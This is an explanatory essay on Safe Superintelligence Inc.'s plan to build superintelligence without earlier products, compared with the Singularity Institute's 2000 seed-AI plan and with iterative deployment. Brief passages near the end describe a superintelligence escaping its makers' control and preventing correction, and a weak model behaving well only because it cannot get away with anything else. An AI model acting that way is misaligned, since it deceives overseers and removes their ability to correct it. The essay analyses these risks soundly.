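# Safe Superintelligence Inc. and the plan for a small team to build safe superintelligence directly

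## How Safe Superintelligence Inc. was founded and what it promised

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial intelligence company that Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded in June 2024. They promised to build only a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing before it. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence had a similar plan in 2000, when it set out to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small private team. "Friendly" meant that the AI's goals would be, and remain, good for humanity.

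SSI has had far more money to try it, roughly $8 billion according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), a forecast dated 14 November. The company had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months to that date, and it still had not by early December.

### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. Definitions differ mainly in how much they demand. A loose one, in the Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, covers any AI system smarter than humans. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, ask for an AI that substantially outdoes people in every capacity, economic, scientific and military ones included. (Their essay comes from the Machine Intelligence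 Research Institute, or MIRI, the name that the Singularity Institute took in 2013.)

Superintelligence, on either definition, means more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI about as capable as a person in all areas. Press coverage of SSI sometimes treated the two as the same. The difference matters for the company's plan because a laboratory building superintelligence would presumably have an AGI first and would have to decide what to do with it. Bensinger and colleagues expect the time between the two to be short. They point to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning against the weakest professionals to never losing against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a weak guide to how fast AI would make the same progress at, say, running a company.

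Alignment is the work of making an AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. It is hard because developers do not write a modern model's behaviour line by line. They train the model, then test it to find out how it behaves. A mismatch between intended and actual aims is mostly a nuisance in a weak model but far more dangerous in a superintelligence. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like the field's current methods. They are among the more pessimistic experts, but people outside MIRI also worry about extinction. Sutskever signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

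Compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models, is expensive, which explains much about how the industry works. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a commercial arm, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was "to pay the bills" for compute, according to *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024). SSI's founders wanted to do the research of a frontier lab without also running that kind of business.

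### The founders and the break with OpenAI

Much of the early interest in SSI came from Sutskever's record. He was born in the Soviet Union in 1986, grew up in Jerusalem, and earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2012 he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success turned much of the field towards deep learning. After a few years at Google, he co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist. He was an early believer in scaling, the idea that models improve when developers use more data, parameters and compute with much the same method. OpenAI built the GPT models behind ChatGPT on that idea. In 2023 he and Jan Leike became co-leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment project, which aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years.

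Of the other two founders, Gross had led AI work at Apple and co-founded a start-up called Cue, and Levy had worked with Sutskever at OpenAI, according to Yeung (2024), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever announces new startup to tackle safe superintelligence*. Gross left SSI in June 2025, and Sutskever then became chief executive and Levy president, according to Sutskever's message to staff and investors in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025).

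The main events of Sutskever's break with OpenAI are undisputed. On 17 November 2023 he and three other board members, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, removed Altman as chief executive. The board's chair, Greg Brockman, opposed the move and resigned at once, and hundreds of employees threatened to follow. Three days later Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part, and he signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Altman was back within about a week. Sutskever gave up his board seat and dropped out of public view. On 14 May 2024 he announced that he was leaving the company. Leike resigned soon afterwards, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI had broken a promise to give their team 20% of its compute.

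His motives are harder to establish. The best evidence on the vote is his sworn testimony of 11 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he told the court he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had spent about that long collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying". He confirmed that he had written the board a memo to that effect, and said he reversed his position to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Toner also raised concerns about Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, and said there was no single cause. These complaints are about Altman's conduct, but Republic World quotes Sutskever as saying that conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

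Many press accounts give a more ideological reason. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), which reported a launch that never happened, says Sutskever wanted to hold the models back for the public's safety while Altman wanted profit. Hinton told Bloomberg much the same in June 2024, though he had never worked at OpenAI. But Sutskever wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build an AGI "both safe and beneficial". That message is also weak evidence, because, as Hetzner notes, OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened leavers who criticised the company with the loss of their vested shares. SSI's design may well be a response to OpenAI's commercial turn, but this is an inference drawn more from the design itself and Leike's complaints than from anything Sutskever said under oath about the vote.

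### The announcement of 19 June 2024

Sutskever announced the new company on social media five weeks after he left, and the three founders put a statement on an otherwise bare website. The statement is little more than 200 words long and is also a job advertisement. It contains no research method, timetable or definition of "safe", so it takes fairly close reading to learn much from it.

The founders of Safe Superintelligence begin by asserting that superintelligence is "within reach" and call building a safe one "the most important technical problem of our time". By calling the problem technical, they present safety as something engineers and scientists can solve inside a laboratory. They do not mention law, governments or outside inspection.

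The company also claimed to be the first "straight-shot" lab, "with one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". This meant building superintelligence directly, without selling or releasing weaker systems first. That wording alone could still have allowed the company to offer previews of its product or publish research along the way. Sutskever largely ruled this out in a remark to Bloomberg, which GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* quotes, that the company "will not do anything else up until then". He added that this would spare it the pressure of running a large, complicated product and of a "competitive rat race".

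In a September 2024 interview with Reuters, he repeated that SSI's first product would be safe superintelligence. Asked whether the company would release an AI as smart as humans before that, he said that the world would have changed so much by then that it was difficult to give a definitive plan, and that the decision might not be the company's alone. The promise still ruled out releasing ordinary chatbots first, but it was less firm about systems close to superintelligence.

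The statement's central passage concerns safety and capabilities, "capabilities" being the field's word for what an AI can do. The founders write that they approach the two "in tandem", as problems for "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs". They then say that they will advance capabilities as fast as possible while "making sure our safety always remains ahead". These are not quite the same commitment. Two things that move in tandem move together, whereas here one of them must lead. A charitable reading is that a single team works on both and never lets capability overtake safety. But the founders offer no measure of either, and without one it is unclear what "ahead" would rule out. (Sutskever compared the kind of safety he had in mind to nuclear safety, which indicates how serious a failure he was thinking of but not how to test for one.)

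His comments to Reuters make the passage harder to interpret. He said SSI had identified "a mountain" somewhat different from his earlier work, and that everything known about AI would change once someone reached the top. "At that point, the most important superintelligence safety work will take place," he said. If the most important safety work comes after the breakthrough, safety can hardly be ahead of capability before then, at least in the plain sense. Perhaps he meant that researchers cannot study the safety of a new kind of system until they have one, and that safety must then lead before anyone scales the system up or releases it. That would be a coherent position, but a narrower promise than saying safety will "always" be ahead.

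The next sentence is "This way, we can scale in peace," which ETCentric's *Sutskever Targets Safe Superintelligence with New Company* took as a statement of the company's goal. "This way" refers to keeping safety ahead, so "peace" means first of all not having to worry that a larger model will be beyond its makers' control. The following sentence, about commercial pressure, suggests a second meaning, freedom from customers and rivals. Sutskever only hinted to Reuters at what SSI would scale. Everyone talks about the scaling hypothesis, he said, and "everyone neglects to ask, what are we scaling?" He expected the formula behind the past decade's progress to change.

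The founders write that their focus means no distraction by "management overhead or product cycles" and that their business model leaves safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The qualifier "short-term" matters because the company's investors expect a return at some point. Hetzner observed the day after the launch that the founders had not explained how they would pay the bills or reward those investors, or whether SSI would cap its backers' profits as OpenAI then did. The founders also write that the team, the investors and the business model are "all aligned" towards safe superintelligence, but they name no contract, charter or board that would keep them so.

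The rest of the announcement is about recruitment. SSI would have offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, where the founders said they had deep roots, and would hire a "lean, cracked team" ("cracked" is slang for exceptionally skilled) to work on superintelligence "and nothing else". The founders presented small size as an advantage, which fits the earlier talk of breakthroughs. A few very good people might find a missing idea, but a small team is a handicap if what's missing is mostly labour and machinery.

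### Six premises

The plan works only if several separate things are true. Put as plainly as possible, they are these:

1. A company can reach a safe superintelligence without selling or releasing weaker systems on the way.
2. A small team of exceptional researchers can find the breakthroughs that superintelligence requires, even in competition with much larger laboratories.
3. Investors will pay for years of research without pressing for products in a way that bends the work.
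4. The company can keep its main research secret without making the result less safe.
5. The same people can advance capabilities as fast as possible and still keep safety ahead.
6. SSI can be among the first to build superintelligence, and the world is safer for having one more safety-minded builder in the race.

The founders state most of this fairly directly in their announcement, but not the secrecy. Sutskever addressed that when Reuters asked him about open-sourcing (publishing work for anyone to use). He said that no AI company was open-sourcing its primary work any longer and that "the same holds true for us", though he hoped to release some of the safety research. He described secrecy as normal practice and did not argue that it makes AI safer.

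The premise about being among the first is an inference. If SSI can build superintelligence, richer laboratories probably can too, and a safe system that arrives long after an unsafe one may be too late to help. This reasoning is consistent with the founders' wish to move "as fast as possible". Sutskever told Reuters that he had a very high opinion of the industry and expected other companies to recognise the challenge in time. He claimed for SSI only that "we think we can make a contribution". He did not say whether this would require finishing first or just being close enough to influence the others.

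The premises also depend on one another. A company that sells nothing has no revenue, so the straight shot depends on patient investors, and the more compute the research needs, the more patient they must be. Closer competitors make speed more important, which makes the safety promise harder to keep. Secrecy makes that promise hard to check, because outsiders have no product to test or paper to read and must take the founders' word for whether safety is ahead of capabilities.

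## The Singularity Institute's original plan to build the AI itself

The Singularity Institute's first plan called for open-source software, commercial products and a whole new industry, which is nearly the opposite of what SSI proposes. The institute began to share several of SSI's premises only when its main thinker changed course in the summer of 2000.

### The first plan: an AI industry by 2010

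Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he published *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence smarter than any human. Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to reach it with a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person, redesign itself to be more intelligent, and then use the extra intelligence to redesign itself again.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, a message announcing the plan to a mailing list, set a target date of 2010, which was more a deadline than a prediction. He chose it mainly because he believed that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and that AI had to come first. He thought 2005 would be better still, and that nobody could count on having until 2020. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's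 AI Risk Estimates*, a critical look back at these forecasts, thinks the race with nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute.

In January Yudkowsky did not think a small team could win that race. He wrote that a true mind was too complex for any single project to build with the money it could realistically hope to raise. He wanted volunteers to build the core of the AI as open-source software, like the operating system Linux, and companies to adapt it to their own needs. It would first help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply. Yudkowsky reckoned that information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States, so a significant saving would give companies a strong reason to adopt and improve the AI. Learning to understand other people's programs would also be a step towards the AI understanding its own code.

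Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan had fourteen stages, beginning with a new programming language called Flare. The thirteenth was the seed AI, which he called Elisson, and he wrote that everything else on the timeline existed only to create the largest possible base of support for it. He allowed about four years for attracting a substantial number of users and six for everything else, but called his development times "wild guesses". Unlike SSI's founders, he thought the project needed visible achievements along the way, because growth "requires interim successes".

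### The institute and the change of plan

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. From 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its main purpose on Form 990, its annual tax return, as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In a 2001 notice about the institute's new tax-exempt status, published on the Foresight Institute's news site, Yudkowsky wrote that the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity by designing, developing, and teaching" the seed AI that would become the first smarter-than-human AI.

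By then he had dropped most of the plan he published in January. On 1 September 2000 he marked large parts of it obsolete. A note he added at the top replaced the long timeline with "three stages of a seed AI designed by a private research team", but he did not describe the stages there. He wrote that starting an AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary, and that the institute did not currently plan to develop its AI by an open-source method. His main reason was that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed. If seed AI proved harder than expected, the old plan would remain as a fallback.

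The better understanding came from a design paper older than the institute. Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished first version in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* in September 1998. One alternative title he offered was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", where "Power" meant a superintelligence. He rushed out a second version in May 2000, about ten weeks before the founding. In Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he described it as a discussion of how to build a general intelligence that can understand and rewrite its own code. The founders therefore had at least the outline of a design before they started the institute.

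People who followed Yudkowsky's writing noticed the change. In an early 2001 mailing-list thread, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, one member asked whether he expected a runaway in 2008 because of a software breakthrough on roughly existing hardware or because of much better hardware, and guessed the first. Apparently it was Yudkowsky who replied, and he began by saying that he had stopped thinking of the seed AI as something the whole human race would build in the distant future by networking its computers.

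### How a seed AI would grow

Yudkowsky said he had invented the term "seed AI". In *Re: AI* (1999), he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture, the overall design of how its parts work together. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, most people who hoped to build a general AI were trying to write a mind that would be about as capable as a human from the start. A seed AI could begin well below that level, as long as it could improve itself.

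The programmers would first have to design a mind. Yudkowsky expected this to take a tremendous amount of original work, and he dismissed the older hope that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) later divided general intelligence into five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The 2000 plan built the mind from modules, each covering one subject. A module for computer code, for example, would let the AI hold a program in memory, notice simple facts about it, understand what its parts were for, and invent new code to meet a goal. Yudkowsky compared this module to the part of the human brain that handles vision. People have no such part for code, so he likened a human programmer to a blind painter and expected an AI with the right module to have a large natural advantage.

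Once the design was finished, the programmers would explain to the seed AI how it worked, from the lowest-level code up to the reasons for the architecture, in a form that it could understand and change. They would also give it the goal of "better thinking", which Yudkowsky defined as better representing, predicting and manipulating reality. Developers who train a modern model could not explain it this way, because they often don't know how it works themselves.

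The AI's first useful changes to itself would be modest. It would find slow parts of its own code and make them faster, much as a compiler does when it turns a programmer's text into machine instructions. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI at this stage might produce a superbly optimised version of itself, but not a wholly new design. If a program cannot think of a better design, speeding it up only makes it get stuck sooner. To go further, the AI would need enough creativity to improve its architecture, and he had already identified this as the likely bottleneck in the 1998 essay *Singularity Analysis*.

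After that point, the AI would no longer need the programmers. Each improvement to its architecture would make it better at designing the next one, a process called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought this would continue until the AI either reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology and build its own.

He expected the final stage to go very quickly. If the machines in the institute's basement were not powerful enough, the team would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, for a couple of million dollars. He also recommended having a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, if the institute could afford it. He guessed that full nanotechnology might take a couple of days with a superintelligence in charge.

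His main argument for expecting such rapid progress was that the AI would be unlikely to stop at the human level, because nothing about that level is special to a machine that can rewrite itself. He added that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals were, so a fairly small difference between brains can make a large difference to programming ability. The first point is reasonable, but the second is hardly evidence, since Neanderthals never had the chance to program. Neither point settles how hard further improvements become. An AI that has just become a better designer has also used up the easiest improvements, and if the remaining ones get harder faster than the AI gets smarter, its growth will slow down.

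Yudkowsky knew this was the weak spot. In *Singularity Analysis* he replied to a critic named More, who was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead immediately to "drastically superintelligent thinkers". Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. The seed AI design in *Coding a Transhuman AI* grew partly out of his attempt to answer it.

### Why a few people seemed to be enough

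If a seed AI works, its makers only have to write a program that can start improving itself, and the AI does the rest of the work of becoming superintelligent. The size of the team then depends on how good the program must be before it can continue without them. In January 2000 Yudkowsky thought this threshold was so high that reaching it would take "planet-years" of other people's experience. By September he thought it was lower, so there was less to write and he needed fewer people.

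He had some confidence in small teams even in the January plan, where he wrote that an institute of a couple of dozen people could probably get all the way to the Singularity if it had unlimited time. The plan included an industry to speed up the work, because of nanotechnology. He also thought he already had the main ideas. He wrote that the plan did not depend on finding another genius because the things he already had specific ideas for doing were enough, though he was sure he would look back on this in five years and laugh.

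For years, Yudkowsky continued to imagine a small team building the AI. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which Garfinkel quotes, he described the scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a few programmers combine their own new insights with published science and create an AI that can reprogram itself. Garfinkel objects that the scenario depends on AI progress coming from people writing code, as it did at the time. Since then, progress has come largely from training models on huge amounts of data with huge amounts of compute, which fits better with Hanson's side of the argument because he gave more weight to both.

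Garfinkel says that he chose unflattering examples and had not properly read some of the technical papers, so his essay isn't a balanced verdict on Yudkowsky's forecasting. But the point about compute doesn't depend on which examples he chose. It counts heavily against a superintelligence on a few million dollars' worth of rented hardware, but much less against self-improvement itself, since an AI that needs an enormous data centre could still help design its successor. Those with the data centre would then gain the most, though, and a small team would need a great deal of money to be among them.

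The institute's one large programming project also went badly. It began developing Flare, a programming language, in July 2001, claiming that Flare could solve problems no other language realistically could, and cancelled the project in 2003. This suggests that Yudkowsky and his colleagues were poor judges of how much they could build. It is little evidence about seed AI, because Yudkowsky had chosen Flare as the easy and conventional part of the plan.

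### The forecast of 2005 to 2020

The institute's best-known prediction comes from "Introduction to the Singularity", a page on its first website. The prediction was online by 17 October 2000, when the Internet Archive saved a copy of the page. The institute's best guess was that its final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute warned that this was only a guess, as always with basic research, and depended heavily on funding.

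Garfinkel dates the prediction to 2001, but the archived copy shows that it was made within three months of the founding, just after the change to a private team. In the January plan, 2010 was the date by which someone had to finish, with the help of an entire industry. After the change, the new page gave 2010 as an estimate of when the institute itself would probably finish, without the industry. The page presents the forecast as the institute's rather than Yudkowsky's, though it rested on his design and writers generally attribute it to him.

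The institute had not built such an AI by 2020 and has not built one since. A shortage of money would not easily explain how wrong the forecast was, though the institute's remark about funding offers a partial excuse, and nobody can prove that ten times the money would have made no difference. Garfinkel finds little in the technical work of those years that has clearly been useful to later AI development, and developers have since made progress with a method that Yudkowsky did not expect to work. With more funding, the institute would probably have spent more money on the same design.

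### From arriving soon to getting it right

In the earliest documents, Yudkowsky worried far more about the AI arriving too late than about what it would do once it arrived. The seed AI would enhance itself until it could "decide what to do next". In November 1999 he wrote that he was certainly not worrying about it becoming a nemesis of humanity. The January plan did call for a safe and fairly complete system of goals before the AI came anywhere near taking off, but this was one requirement among dozens. The institute was still confident in October 2000. Its page said that smarter-than-human minds built to its own design would be friendly to humanity, and that otherwise the institute would not exist.

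Over the next few years he changed his mind. Timelines dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. The main document of the change is *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length work from June of that year. It defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world, including systems far beyond the human level.

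Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to be cautious in the way a bridge engineer is. A cautious forecast of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer designs the bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He thought AI designers should likewise assume that the AI goes from its starting point to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it drastically changes its own architecture without human help, and that nobody can shut down the first version if something goes wrong. On those assumptions, the makers have to "get it right the first time", with no unrecoverable errors.

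He did not regard these assumptions only as a safety margin. He thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, and that the first self-improving AI to pass the human level would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. It follows that the makers must settle the AI's goals before the growth starts, because afterwards they may have no way to correct them. (Yudkowsky took it as nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes, so he wanted an AI that would help to find and fix them.)

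This put his two aims in competition, because every year the institute spent on the AI's goals was a year lost in the race against nanotechnology. SSI's founders face the same difficulty when they promise to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Yudkowsky gradually came to favor safety, as the institute's tax forms show. In 2007 the institute's mission became developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and supporting a community of researchers. From 2010 the mission referred to developing the theory of such an AI. The institute later gave up building the AI itself, and from 2013 its official mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and to build one only "as necessary".

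### Descent or resemblance

SSI resembles the September 2000 plan much more than the January one. Both the later institute and SSI meant to build superintelligence with a small private team, without creating an industry first or developing the main system in the open. Both gave safety as a reason for existing. Sutskever may have got the idea from Yudkowsky, directly or through other people.

Some of the institute's early contacts became important in the companies where modern AI developed. Peter Thiel, the investor, matched donations to the institute up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–2006 and joined its board of advisers that February, according to Timelines. He later invested in DeepMind and was one of OpenAI's first backers. Dario Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, was on a phone call in 2011 in which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and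 Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the institute, discussed its work. The call is only weak evidence that Amodei learned anything from the institute.

Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing, since he opened the post with the opinion that Yudkowsky, by then a fierce critic of the AI companies, had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. Even so, the post is good evidence that the institute's ideas were circulating among OpenAI's founders, including Sutskever.

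But none of this is evidence about Sutskever's reasons. He took no part in any of these contacts, and SSI's announcement does not mention the institute. SSI's research method, if it has one, almost certainly doesn't come from *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Sutskever's technical background is in neural networks and scaling, and the case for scaling is very close to the view Yudkowsky rejected in 2000, when he wrote that a mind would not come from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware.

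The evidence shows that the two plans are similar, and some indirect influence on the general idea is quite possible. But Sutskever could have arrived at his plan without Yudkowsky. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is close and dangerous, and who has just left a company that he saw become absorbed in products, could easily decide to start a small laboratory that makes none. The two men also had different dangers in mind. Yudkowsky first wanted a small team because it might build AI before nanotechnology arrived, and he only later came to worry about the AI itself. Sutskever signed a warning about extinction from AI a year before he founded SSI.

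## The straight shot: no products before superintelligence

SSI has no products, and its founders promised not to sell any until they had built a superintelligence. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 25 November 2025, Sutskever defended this promise, gave the case against it, and said that the company might change its plan.

### What the promise rules out

Companies could follow the straight-shot rule more or less strictly. One might refuse to sell weaker systems but still give them away. Another might not let the public use them at all. A third might keep even the superintelligence in the laboratory until it was finished, then release it to everyone at once.

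The founders clearly ruled out selling anything before superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence's *Superintelligence is within reach* calls superintelligence "our entire product roadmap". Sutskever said at the time that the company would do nothing else before then, which seems to rule out a free chatbot as well. But he has not promised to release the superintelligence all at once. In Patel's interview transcript, *Ilya Sutskever*, he says he would expect a gradual release even in a straight shot, and that the only question is "what is the first thing that you get out of the door".

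The promise therefore means that the first system people outside SSI can use must be a superintelligence, but SSI can release that system as slowly as it likes.

A research paper is allowed under this definition, because nobody can use a paper as an AI system. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Sutskever has left open the option of publishing work on the safety of superintelligence while keeping the main research private. A public demonstration is probably allowed too, as long as the audience can only watch.

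A limited preview is harder to classify. FutureSearch suggests that SSI's gradual release could start with restricted access for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This would just be a cautious first step if the model were already a superintelligence, but giving outsiders a weaker model would, on a strict reading, break SSI's promise even if nobody paid. The breach would be small if only a few testers used the model to look for faults. It would become large if companies started to rely on the preview in their own work, because SSI would then have users asking for improvements, which the founders wanted to avoid.

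SSI's promise to release no products before superintelligence is hardest to apply to a system that can learn any job but does not yet know how to do one. Whether releasing it would break the promise depends on what counts as a superintelligence, which Sutskever defines in an unusual way.

### Sutskever's case for staying out of the market

Sutskever's main argument is that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs. He told Patel that he liked the idea of SSI staying out of it while doing its research, and appearing in public "only when we are ready, and not before". GZERO Media reported that he had already spoken of a rat race when he launched the company.

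Sutskever did not tell Patel which trade-offs he meant, but he had described a likely one earlier in the interview, when he tried to explain why models do so well on difficult tests and still make elementary mistakes at work. For example, a model might fix a software bug by introducing a second one, then bring back the first when the user complains. He said one possible reason is that developers want good test scores on release day and design some of the training around the tests. He compared the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but would probably have a worse career than a talented student who practised for only 100 hours. A company with no launch date has less reason to design training around tests. It also doesn't need its researchers to work on product features, which Sutskever said many researchers at other companies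 have to do.

These are reasons to expect better research from SSI, but they bear on safety only indirectly. One could also argue that a company in a hurry to release a model will cut its safety testing short. Leike made roughly this complaint about OpenAI when he resigned, but Sutskever did not raise it with Patel.

The straight shot also only postpones the rat race. Sutskever expects that when one company releases an AI that learns like a person, others will rush to match it and then compete on price, as they have with earlier models. SSI would enter that market with the most powerful system it had built and no experience of running a service. Companies that have sold chatbots for years at least have practice handling misuse and withdrawing bad updates.

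Something else Sutskever said provides a better argument for the straight shot. Patel suggested that whoever first released such a learner would show everyone else how to build one. Sutskever thought a release would make it clear "that something different is possible, and that is information", but would not make the method clear. Other companies would then try to work out how it was done. If he is right, releasing a weaker version early would set rivals to work sooner. A safety-minded company with a breakthrough would therefore have a good reason to keep it off the market, even if its researchers were happy to work on products.

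### The case for iterative deployment

Most frontier labs release successively stronger systems so that developers and society can learn from each, an approach called iterative deployment. OpenAI is its best-known advocate. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023) that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because it would give people and governments time to understand the technology and adapt. He also wanted OpenAI to gain experience by running each system in the real world.

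OpenAI gave a more technical reason in *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* in March 2025. The company had once pictured AGI as a single leap, which is partly why it treated its early model GPT-2 so cautiously. It now expected a series of gradually better systems, and so argued that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, argues that some safety problems appear only in large models, so safety researchers need to work with the most capable ones. The company also said that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research before offering it to the public. This reasoning supports building frontier models more than releasing them, and SSI could accept most of it without selling anything.

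Both companies still release their models, but their leaders now want more control over how fast the field moves. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories jointly cap the intelligence of their systems and raise the cap only once they had adequate safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a second essay under the title *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), part of a weekly survey of AI news, describes the essay as a five-part vision of what AI legislation needs to include. Under iterative deployment, each company originally judged for itself when it was ready for the next step. Altman and Brockman would now give rival laboratories some say in that decision, and Amodei would involve legislators.

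In the interview, Patel made the engineering case. He could not think of another discipline in which people had made the finished product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash much less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux have become much harder to find. He thought this was mostly because people used these systems, noticed the failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason why superhuman AI should be different.

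The comparison leaves out testing before release. Aircraft makers fly prototypes for a long time before carrying passengers, and SSI can likewise test its models privately. But a company of roughly 50 people will not find as many faults as millions of users would. Patel added that some of the harm might come from how people use a superintelligence rather than from a malevolent machine. Nobody knows how people will behave around one, and that is hard to learn in a laboratory. He thought gradual access would spread out the impact and help people prepare.

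Sutskever's own argument for releasing AI is that people believe what they see. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do can be interesting, but watching an AI do it is "incomparable". This argument is narrower than Patel's, because SSI could show people a powerful system in a public demonstration without releasing it, whereas developers learn from a system's failures only if people use it. A demonstration would also give Sutskever's rivals information they could use, since one impressive enough to alarm a government would presumably interest Google too.

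Sutskever told Patel that SSI differs from other companies mainly in its technical approach. The more its system differs from GPT or Claude, the less anyone can learn about its likely failures from theirs. This weakens a reply SSI could make, that other companies' products already give society all the practice it needs with powerful AI, so very little is lost if one small company releases nothing. That reply would be fair from a company building the usual kind of model.

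### When a failure cannot be undone

People can learn from a failure only if someone survives it. After an airliner crashes, investigators look for the cause and manufacturers fix the other aircraft. If a superintelligence got out of its makers' control and stopped them from correcting it, they would not get a second attempt. Yudkowsky made this point in 2001 when he wrote that the designers of a Friendly AI had to get it right the first time.

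This is a serious limit on iterative deployment, but developers can still learn a great deal before they reach it. A weak system can fail badly without causing a catastrophe, and its developers can use what they learn to build a stronger one. How much that helps depends on whether the stronger system fails in similar ways. OpenAI's reasoning from 2025 assumes fairly steady progress. If Bensinger and colleagues are right that superintelligence will come soon after AGI, there may be few useful failures in between. A model might also behave well only because it is too weak to get away with anything else, so its good record would mislead developers. They probably won't know beforehand which release will be the first they can't take back.

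None of this favours the straight shot, though, because skipping the weaker releases doesn't in itself make the last one safer. SSI would have to get the same dangerous release right with less practice. A developer who worries about irreversible failure has reason to test for longer, restrict what the system can do, or not build it at all.

Releasing no products before superintelligence could make things safer if weaker releases speed up the race so much that everyone has less time to prepare. The choice depends on whether developers learn enough from early releases to make up for the lost time. A company with the same methods as its rivals should fairly clearly release its models. Frontier labs already release strong ones, so holding back would hardly slow the race, and the company would miss the lessons. The choice would be much harder for a company that had found something new, because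 a release could teach more to both its rivals and its own safety researchers.

### What Sutskever conceded

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight for superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He saw a lot of merit in the plan but gave two reasons why it might change. The pragmatic reason was that timelines might turn out to be long. The other was that having the best and most powerful AI out in the world has a lot of value. He later said the benefit of AI being in public would be a reason for SSI "to not be quite straight shot".

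He also described this as a change of mind over the past year. "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance," he said. He argued that people find it very hard to imagine systems that do not exist yet, so "you've got to be showing the thing." He compared this to young people talking about being old and frail, who can try to imagine it but then come back to a reality in which they are neither. He thought that most people who work on AI have the same difficulty, because future systems will be so different from what they see every day.

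Sutskever expected that once AI became visibly more powerful, fierce competitors would begin to work together on safety, and governments and the public would want to do something. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken a small first step toward working together. He also expected AI companies to become "much more paranoid" when their systems began to feel powerful. He thought the systems did not feel powerful yet because they still made so many mistakes.

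Altman and Brockman's proposal a year later fits these predictions quite well. It is weaker evidence that companies must release AI for the predictions to come true, because the leaders of a frontier lab see their own models before the public does. Showing AI to outsiders matters more for legislators and voters, who cannot see unreleased models.

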